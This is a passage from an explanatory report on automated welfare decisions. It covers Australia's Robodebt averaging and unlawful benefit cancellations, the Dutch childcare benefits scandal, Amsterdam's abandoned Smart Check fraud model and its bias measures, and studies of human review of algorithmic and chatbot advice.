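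Averaging gives the right yearly total for someone who stays on the benefit all year and earns between A$200 and A$800 every fortnight, because under the simplified rule she loses 50 cents of benefit for each extra dollar, whichever fortnight she earns it in. Averaging can also hide an overpayment. Someone who fails to report A$200 in each of 13 fortnights receives A$650 too much, but her average over the year is A$100 a fortnight, which doesn't reduce the benefit.

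The large false debts went to people who worked for part of the year and claimed benefits for the rest. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in an article for Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Pilot tests had found errors in 95% of cases, and most of the errors overstated the debt, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*.

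### The checks that the department removed

The Department of Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but an official then looked into each case:

| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 files a year, chosen as the likeliest overpayments | About 20,000 letters a week from September 2016 |
| Use of tax data | A reason to examine the file | Enough for a debt unless the person disproved it |
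| First step | An official read the file and contacted the person | The person had to explain the difference online |
| Missing pay details | The official required them from the employer | The person had to find them |
| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement | Automatic if the department had no other evidence it accepted |
| Period covered | Reviews each year | Going back about five years |

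The burden of proof therefore moved to the citizen, who often could not meet it. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters to push people towards the website, and staff had instructions to send callers there too.

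Many people never saw the letter, because the department sent it to old addresses and to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people got in touch. When someone did not reply, the department treated the averaged figure as confirmed. People who replied to confirm that their yearly total was correct could be harmed just as much, because they got no warning that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

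The case for the scheme was that people who were overpaid should generally pay the money back, and that the department had found 866,857 possible overpayments for just three financial years, far more than its officials could examine. Everyone also had a chance to correct the figures, and a government lawyer later described averaging as a "last resort" for people who gave no information. But failing to answer a letter is not evidence that someone earned money in a particular fortnight, and the department had the legal power to ask employers for the missing details. Checking fewer cases properly would probably have lost little money, since the 20,000 or so files officials already reviewed each year were the ones with the largest discrepancies.

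### Five years of legal warnings

The government had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that it might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, a briefing to Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, mentioned that the plan would need a change in legislation, and he told officials to develop the plan.

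Within weeks, the warning had disappeared. The proposal that went to ministers did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed and that how income was assessed would not change. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015. The proposal was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

After false debts became national news in December 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated the scheme. The Department of Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging but cited no statute or court case. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and falsely said that the scheme had changed since then. His April 2017 report criticised technical problems but accepted that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers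 and officials then used the report for years to answer critics. The Ombudsman had the independence to question the departments, but his conclusion depended on the information they gave him.

People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members cancelled Robodebts because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level or stopped using averaging. Instead, it followed the tribunal's directions in each case, looked for other evidence about that person, and kept using averaging for everyone else. As in Tennessee, an appeal could help the person who brought it without fixing the fault for others. First-level decisions were not public, but an appeal by the department would have made the reasoning public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the department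 did not appeal the 2017 decisions of Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal.

In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging tax data in this way was not permissible. The Department of Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. In 2019, two people took their cases to the Federal Court. The government recalculated the first person's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. That September, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government settled the second case in November, with a court declaration to the same effect, and announced that it would stop raising debts on averages alone.

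### What Robodebt cost and who answered for it

The government claimed an average of about A$4,070 per person. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people, partly by reducing their current benefits and taking their tax refunds. In May 2020 it promised to repay what it had collected through averaging and cancel the debts still outstanding.

The refunds could not undo the distress the scheme had caused. The Royal Commission describes people who first heard of a debt from a debt collector, young people in despair and a young man's suicide. Beach writes in his judgment that there are many documented cases of deaths connected to Robodebts. Even people who proved they owed nothing had to spend weeks piecing together the details of old jobs, often while short of money.

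The Royal Commission found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. It also found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister from 2016, had abused his power by using benefit recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC).

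The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate. An inspector then found that the NACC's head had not properly withdrawn from the matter despite his ties to one of the six people concerned, according to Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*. The NACC appointed Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, to reconsider the decision independently, and he decided that it should investigate. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the NACC concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared Morrison and the other three officials of corruption, including one who the Royal Commission had also found knowingly took part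 in misleading the Ombudsman.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the report. The NACC can compel people to answer questions, but it noted that key admissions made to it are not admissible in criminal proceedings. It judged the remaining evidence too weak. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct. Inquiries established who did what in unusual detail, which largely overcame the problem of many hands. However, the personal consequences came late and were mostly limited to damaged reputations and careers.

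A 2021 settlement gave Robodebt victims A$112 million. The Royal Commission then made thousands of new documents public, and two victims used them to challenge that settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, with A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. A litigation funder's A$35 million commission comes out of the compensation. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether individual officials had deliberately abused their office.

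People who repaid money towards an unlawful debt can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had recovered, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Both groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. If a Robodebt contributed to someone's death, close relatives who suffered a psychiatric illness as a result can also claim. The fixed payments should arrive by February 2027 and the others by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

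Only about 116,000 people had registered for the second settlement by the time of the judgment. Even if all of them are eligible, they make up little more than a quarter of the 433,000. The others will receive nothing more, although the government knows who they are. An automatic payment of A$1,750 to each of the 381,000 people who had repaid money would have reached far more people, but it would have cost about A$667 million, more than the whole settlement.

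### Payments cancelled after the law had changed

In July 2018, while Robodebt was still running, Australia introduced another automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework. It penalises people on unemployment benefits who repeatedly miss appointments, fail to apply for enough jobs or neglect other required tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the software. Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services, pays the benefits and decides on the most serious penalties.

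A jobseeker receives a demerit each time she misses a task without a valid reason. After five demerits and an assessment of whether she is capable of meeting her obligations, she can enter the "penalty zone". In that zone, she loses one week's benefit for the first failure and two weeks' benefit for the second. On the third, she loses the benefit entirely and has to wait four weeks and apply again.

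Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty if they found no reasonable excuse for such a failure. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may" in the law, and officials also had to consider whether cancelling the benefit was appropriate. They might decide, for example, not to cancel it for someone who had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

The software did not change, so it cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, and nobody considered whether cancellation was appropriate. This happened to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found the cancellations unlawful. Australian law lets the department use computer programs for these decisions and treats the results as decisions of its secretary, the department's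 most senior official. But Parliament had given officials a choice about whether to cancel, and the software gave them no opportunity to make it.

Someone had reviewed every one of these cases before the payment stopped, but the review covered only half of the decision. Some of the 964 people might still have lost their benefit if an official had considered everything. It is impossible to say how many, because nobody made that full assessment at the time.

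### Why nobody updated the software

The Ombudsman traced the omission to a series of assumptions. DEWR's policy staff wanted the amendment to support existing practice and thought its lawyers knew that the software cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant, and later said the wording was never designed to support automated decisions. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the change from "must" to "may" and said it was "critically important" to discuss it. Within days, DEWR assured the agency that policies and processes would stay the same, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

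Quality checks also missed the fault. DEWR tested whether the software followed the department's business rules, the written instructions that programmers turn into code, but could not show that it had tested those rules against the law. Services Australia's reviewers looked for decisions that the law did not support, but they too assumed that automatic cancellation was legal. A tester could have exposed the problem in minutes by entering a jobseeker who had no excuse but had a good reason to keep her benefit, and then looking for a way to record that she should keep it.

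External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman thought it unclear whether DEWR should have stopped them as soon as it heard of the risk, but had no doubt that, once it had the draft, it should have acted well before July. In his view, DEWR had left jobseekers to bear the risk instead of taking it on itself. Another 45 people then lost their payments automatically under a related rule that DEWR did not suspend until September. The department did not inform the Ombudsman until November.

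Two other software errors kept 1,165 jobseekers in the penalty zone for too long. Fixing them caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. In June 2025 a review by Deloitte, the firm behind many American Medicaid systems, found that the software had become increasingly unstable and that nobody could vouch for its decisions.

### The government's reply and the return of penalties

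The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it. DEWR said it was reviewing every cancellation and arranging compensation with Services Australia. When the Ombudsman published a second report in December 2025, DEWR again accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

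DEWR had a poor record on one recommendation. The 2022 law also required its secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, binding rules on matters such as fairness, transparency and privacy for jobseekers who use online services. Over three years later she had not done so, leaving jobseekers without a protection that Parliament had ordered. DEWR said it had paused the draft after the Royal Commission so that the framework would fit the general law on automated decisions that the government was considering. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the rules and revised them later.

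DEWR had suspended further types of penalty while it reviewed the system. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 DEWR confirmed that some of the most severe penalties would resume the following week. The department cited changes to the software and better guidance and training for staff. Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions. DEWR could answer them by publishing the new business rules and test results for cases where an official should choose not to cancel benefits.

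### The promised law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the Australian Government consider a single legal framework for automation in public services. Under it, people affected would have a clear way to seek a review, agencies would explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts would be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also suggested a body with power to audit automated decisions. The *Government Response*, published that November, accepted the recommendations at least in principle.

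Progress since then has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025, and describes the department as still considering whether to develop a framework. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead the framework's development as one of five priorities for AI safety, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. As of early December 2026, the government does not seem to have introduced a bill.

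Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally forbid them to automate discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Private members' bills rarely pass without government support, and Chaney's was still before parliament when OPAX recorded its status.

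Automation has continued to spread, often without public disclosure. In *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, reviewed the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only 17% disclosed that they did so.

Robodebt and the cancellations both broke existing laws, so a new law alone would not have prevented either failure. Disclosing Robodebt's business rules would have helped, because anyone who read them could have seen that the software averaged incomes. Victims and their advisers instead had to work this out from debt notices that did not explain the calculation. For the cancellations, a duty to recheck software whenever the law behind it changes would have helped more.

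The government has taken a small step in that direction. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials who propose legislation to consider how computers will be used in the decisions it covers, and to consult the Attorney-General's Department if the automation needs legal authority. DEWR's policy staff and lawyers might have discovered their misunderstanding in 2021 if they had followed such a procedure. But the guidance applies when officials draft new legislation, so it will not uncover a mismatch in software that is already running.

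Carney, whose tribunal decisions the department had ignored, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that these reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of harm. The Royal Commission's account gives him some support. Officials knew by 2015 that averaging had a legal problem, but they were working for ministers who wanted savings and spoke of benefit recipients as likely cheats.

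## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Like the Australian government, the Dutch tax authority demanded money from people who did not owe it. Over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Robodebt's software had calculated the debts, whereas the Dutch used a statistical risk model to help choose which parents officials would check, and a harsh reading of the law determined how much those parents had to repay. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model for welfare applications but gave up after a live pilot.

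### A score without reasons

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare. About 583,000 households received it when the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported on the scandal in July 2020. The tax authority's benefits office pays the benefit in advance, based on what parents report, and settles the exact amount later. The office cannot check every application by hand.

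From 2013 the office used a model trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. Its features included income and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a low income raised the score. A parent without Dutch nationality could therefore get a higher score than a Dutch parent with the same income and childcare.

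Foreign parents qualify only if they live in the Netherlands legally, so the office had a reason to check some people's residence status. But nationality is a poor substitute for that check, because many foreign parents do live there legally.

Amnesty International examined the model in 2021 and found that officials received no explanation of a high score. They knew the software had picked the file, but not whether the cause was an unusual number of childcare hours, a low income or a foreign passport. An official who could see that nationality had raised the score might have disregarded the score or reported a problem with the model. Instead, officials could only search the file for something wrong, and could not tell parents why the office had chosen them.

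The results of such reviews can also reinforce the bias. If officials check foreign parents most closely, they will find more mistakes among them, and a model trained on those results will give later foreign applicants even higher risk scores.

### The recovery rule and the officials

A high score could lead to a check, but it did not determine how much a parent had to repay. Parents have to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. Until October 2019, the tax authority and the highest administrative court interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to no benefit for that year.

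Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000 and a mother has to pay the other €2,000, but she can prove only €1,500. If the office accepted costs of €11,500 and reduced her benefit in proportion, she would owe:

10,000 − 11,500 × (10,000 / 12,000) ≈ €417

She owed the whole €10,000 under the all-or-nothing rule. A perfectly fair method of choosing people to check would have spread such debts more evenly, but each would have been just as ruinous. The court abandoned the rule in October 2019 and later admitted it should have done so sooner.

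Officials also did a lot of damage without the model. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, describes two complaints that led to the regulator's investigation. One came from a childminding agency in Eindhoven, which discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was recording parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. The other came from a nursery in Almere after half of its parents, nearly all of foreign origin, lost their benefit. When officials suspected a childcare provider of fraud, they sometimes stopped payments to many of its customers at once, before establishing that any of them had done wrong. They also recorded many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which denied them an affordable payment plan.

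Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* probably overstates the algorithm's part in the scandal by giving it a leading role. It is unclear how many victims the algorithm selected, and the recovery rule and the investigations of whole nurseries would have ruined many families even without it.

### Fines, inquiries and compensation

The regulator found three breaches of privacy law. The benefits office had kept unneeded data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities, and it had used nationality in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud. MPs who questioned the government about the findings noted that two of the three breaches involved discrimination (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The state secretary for finance accepted the regulator's conclusions.

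The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) imposed a fine of €2.75 million in a decision dated 25 November 2021. In April 2022 it imposed a second fine of €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines moved money from one part of the state to another, so no official paid anything personally.

Parliament had more power to impose consequences. One of its committees questioned ministers and officials in public and concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to lead the next cabinet. A longer parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reported in February 2024 and again found fault with all three branches of the state.

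Each parent whom the government recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000 and can claim more for larger losses. About 69,000 parents applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 officials had recognised roughly 40,000. The minimum payments to those parents total about €1.2 billion, nearly 200 times the two fines combined. Claims for larger losses have moved slowly, and in 2025 the government was aiming to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027.

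### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers check applications for irregularities and can pass files to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first selection, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find errors more often. It projected that the software would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

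The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid features that can stand in for them, such as postcodes.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city chose an "explainable boosting machine". This type of model adds up separate contributions from individual features and pairs of features, so officials can see what raised a score. The city's model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

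The *Researchworthiness* entry in the government's Algorithm Register describes three human steps after the model flagged an application. One employee checked whether the file deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, decided the application. Staff received training and written instructions against relying too heavily on the model, but experiments with Dutch officials are better evidence of how reviewers behave than the instructions are.

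The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a panel of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, called for the experiment to end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other variables in response to the panel's criticism, but went ahead with the model.

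### Four ways to measure bias

European privacy law prevented the city from giving reporters individual applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports instead sent its tests to city officials, who ran them on the data and returned totals. The reporters therefore had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. For the first version of the model, the figures by nationality were:

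| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share who did not need investigating among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against foreign applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

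The measures conflict because the two groups had different rates of files that staff considered worth investigating. The table implies rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Suppose a model catches 70% of the files that deserve investigation in each group and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. The share of flagged people who did not need investigating would then be:

Dutch: (0.30 × 0.53) / (0.30 × 0.53 + 0.70 × 0.47) ≈ 33%

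Non-Dutch: (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 22%

The model is equally likely to flag an innocent person in either group, but its flags on Dutch applicants are wrong much more often. Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another, which is a slight overstatement because a model that makes fewer mistakes overall can narrow several gaps at once. The different rates may themselves reflect bias, since they come from the judgements of city staff. If investigators were quicker to find fault with foreign applicants, some wrongful flags would be counted as correct.

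### From reweighting to the live pilot

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on about 11 months of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the files it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

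The developers then retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants whose files had not, and less weight to everyone else. This weakened the link the model could learn between a non-Western background and a suspicious file. In tests, the difference in wrongful flags between the nationality groups almost disappeared, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference between parents and people without children grew, which the city had not checked for.

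Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. As more characteristics are combined, the number of groups grows quickly and each contains fewer people, so testing them all is impractical.

In spring and summer 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The bias returned in the opposite direction:

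| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model in tests | Reweighted model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex wrongly flagged more often | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The joint investigation also found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at picking files that deserved investigation. The city, however, reports on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and reduced false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

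The two accounts of the model's performance can't both be right if they use the same comparison. If investigators open more files and the share of justified investigations stays the same, the number of needless ones rises. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker results from the same months to compare it with. The joint investigation, however, describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model. Without published counts from a parallel review, the city's claim of better performance is hard to accept.

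Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

The city reasonably called the results on bias "inconclusive". Suppose the model wrongly flagged 120 of the 1,600 applicants, and half the applicants were women. A 22% gap would then mean 66 women and 54 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The city would have needed around 10,000 applications to detect a true gap of that size reliably. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, but at the pilot's pace that would probably have been too short.

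The city had made preventing discrimination a condition of the project, and De Koning conceded that it could not "definitely" rule discrimination out. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard for him to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city council agreed in April 2024 to end development. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

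### Should the city have tried?

The case for Amsterdam's approach is that the city stopped a poor model before it could harm many people. It tested the model first, gave outsiders access to it and kept to the condition it had set for itself. Rotterdam, by contrast, had never tested whether its own welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and HMRC expanded its child benefit checks despite the many false matches in its pilot.

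But most of the safeguards had not stopped the model. The expert reviewers approved it, and the reweighted version passed the city's bias test. The panel that represented welfare recipients was right to doubt it, but the city overruled them. openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role, but this is truer of the choice of variables than of the decision to stop. Elected councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. The live test and the condition on discrimination led the city to stop the project.

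De Zwart thinks the city should never have run the pilot. He questions whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what a person will do, however carefully it tests the model. He also told the city that it had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Amnesty International opposes this use of AI in social services altogether. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, calls the question difficult. She considers it almost impossible to rule out discrimination, partly because one can establish it only after it has happened. She suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud.

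More safeguards may not persuade applicants to accept AI. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition to it.

An agency still has to choose whom to investigate. Fatma Çapkurt, a law lecturer at Leiden, points out in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (2025) that many public bodies lack the staff to check every application by hand. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that this was also a decision to use a biased process. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the human system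 discriminates but does not see that as a reason to add a model.

Berkers is right that the city should hold caseworkers to the same test. But the city was justified in stopping Smart Check, even though the evidence of bias was weak, because the model showed no clear advantage in finding errors that would outweigh its risks. This is true whether or not a fair model is possible.

Amsterdam has promised a report on bias in how its caseworkers choose whom to investigate but has postponed it several times. In a 2024 draft letter, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city proposed adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion. A random sample would include people whom neither a caseworker nor a model would have picked, so it could show how often each group makes mistakes. It would also put more blameless applicants under investigation, which is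 a reason to keep the sample small and start with a review of their documents instead of a home visit.

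## What studies show about human review in public agencies

Amsterdam and HMRC both have staff review a computer's flag before it leads to a decision on someone's benefit. Safeguards like these work only if people notice when the computer is wrong and don't override it when it is right. Researchers have tested both abilities in experiments and, since 2025, in trials with people who handle benefits.

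### Do people defer to a computer?

Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. If people trusted machines more than experts, they would have followed the algorithm more often than the expert.

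Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow advice from an algorithm more readily than advice from a human expert. Citizens did not, either in an experiment with 605 participants or in another with 904. The larger experiment also varied the ethnic background of the teacher being evaluated. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. They found neither effect when they repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, but they did so shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

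These results offer limited reassurance about human reviewers, because people may follow bad advice from an algorithm no more often than from an expert and still follow both too often. The decisions were also hypothetical, whereas a real official may have dozens of files to finish that day. Agencies would find selective adherence particularly hard to detect, because reviewers could correct a respectable share of errors overall while letting through those that fit a stereotype.

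Green (2021) is much more pessimistic in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An official who approves whatever the system recommends technically complies with a rule against fully automated decisions. Officials who do use their discretion often use it badly. For example, American judges frequently override risk scores to detain defendants the tool recommended releasing, and police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation bias but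 does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

He also thinks these policies move blame to the people with the least power over the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, even though by his own account the software was wrong 96% of the time.

Much of Green's evidence comes from policing and criminal justice, where a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Reviewing a benefit decision may be easier, because the reviewer can often compare it with a payslip. Green also cites an evaluation of the Allegheny child welfare tool in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Working conditions probably matter too. According to earlier research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure may make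 people rely too much on a computer's advice, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces automation bias.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human check works, and to get public approval before using it. Agencies could rarely have met that standard in 2021, because hardly anyone had tested such checks on benefits work.

### Trials with benefits workers

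*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American food benefit. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on mistakes auditors had found in real cases. Some caseworkers worked alone, and the others saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot beside every question. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so they could compare chatbots of different quality.

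| Chatbot's accuracy | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

Even a mediocre chatbot helped on average, but the caseworkers followed some wrong suggestions and rejected some correct ones. On easy questions, which they could often answer alone, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. On hard questions, a chatbot that was always right raised their accuracy from 22% to only 65%, although they would have scored 100% by following every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall the "AI underreliance plateau". It begins at a chatbot accuracy of around 80%, close to the 85% that a real chatbot for these caseworkers scored on the questions. An agency whose chatbot is already that accurate may gain more from helping staff recognise good answers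 than from improving the chatbot further.

The trial is a limited guide to official decisions because these caseworkers advise applicants on a dozen or more programmes and do not decide claims. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up, whereas an official in doubt can check the manual. More than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main results because distraction is part of the job. The results without them were in the same direction.

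Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by 40% on average. This appears to be a proportional increase, since accuracy in the trial rose from 49% to about 70%, or 21 percentage points. The trial put a suggestion beside every question, so it could not predict whether caseworkers would keep asking for suggestions. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, part of the same evaluation, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

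A trial in Colorado came closer to official decision-making. When someone claims unemployment benefit, an official called an adjudicator may have to establish why they left their job, for example if the worker mentions unsafe conditions but the employer says they simply quit. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool the researchers built with the state to suggest topics to pursue and draft questions to the worker and the employer. The adjudicator can edit, delete or add questions before sending them. The researchers randomly assigned adjudicators to work on real past claims with or without the tool, and the state's quality reviewers assessed the questions.

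Adjudicators liked the tool, but in the trial those working without it wrote questions that were just as good and took no longer. Both groups' questions were much better than those in the original files. The tool may have made different adjudicators' work more alike, which would matter to claimants whose result depends on who gets their file.

Without the control group, Colorado would have seen good ratings and a clear improvement on past work, and could easily have bought the tool on that basis. One likely reason for the difference is that adjudicators take more care, or have more time, in a trial than on an ordinary day. If so, smaller caseloads might bring some of the improvement the state hoped to get from AI. The result is also specific to the system tested. Colorado required claimants' data to stay on computers it controlled, so the researchers used models they could run there instead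 of the strongest commercial ones.

### How review can add errors

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, of which 2% are wrong. Reviewers look at all of them, catch 60% of the errors and wrongly overturn 3% of the sound decisions:

errors fixed = 0.60 × 2,000 = 1,200

errors missed = 2,000 − 1,200 = 800

sound decisions spoiled = 0.03 × 98,000 = 2,940

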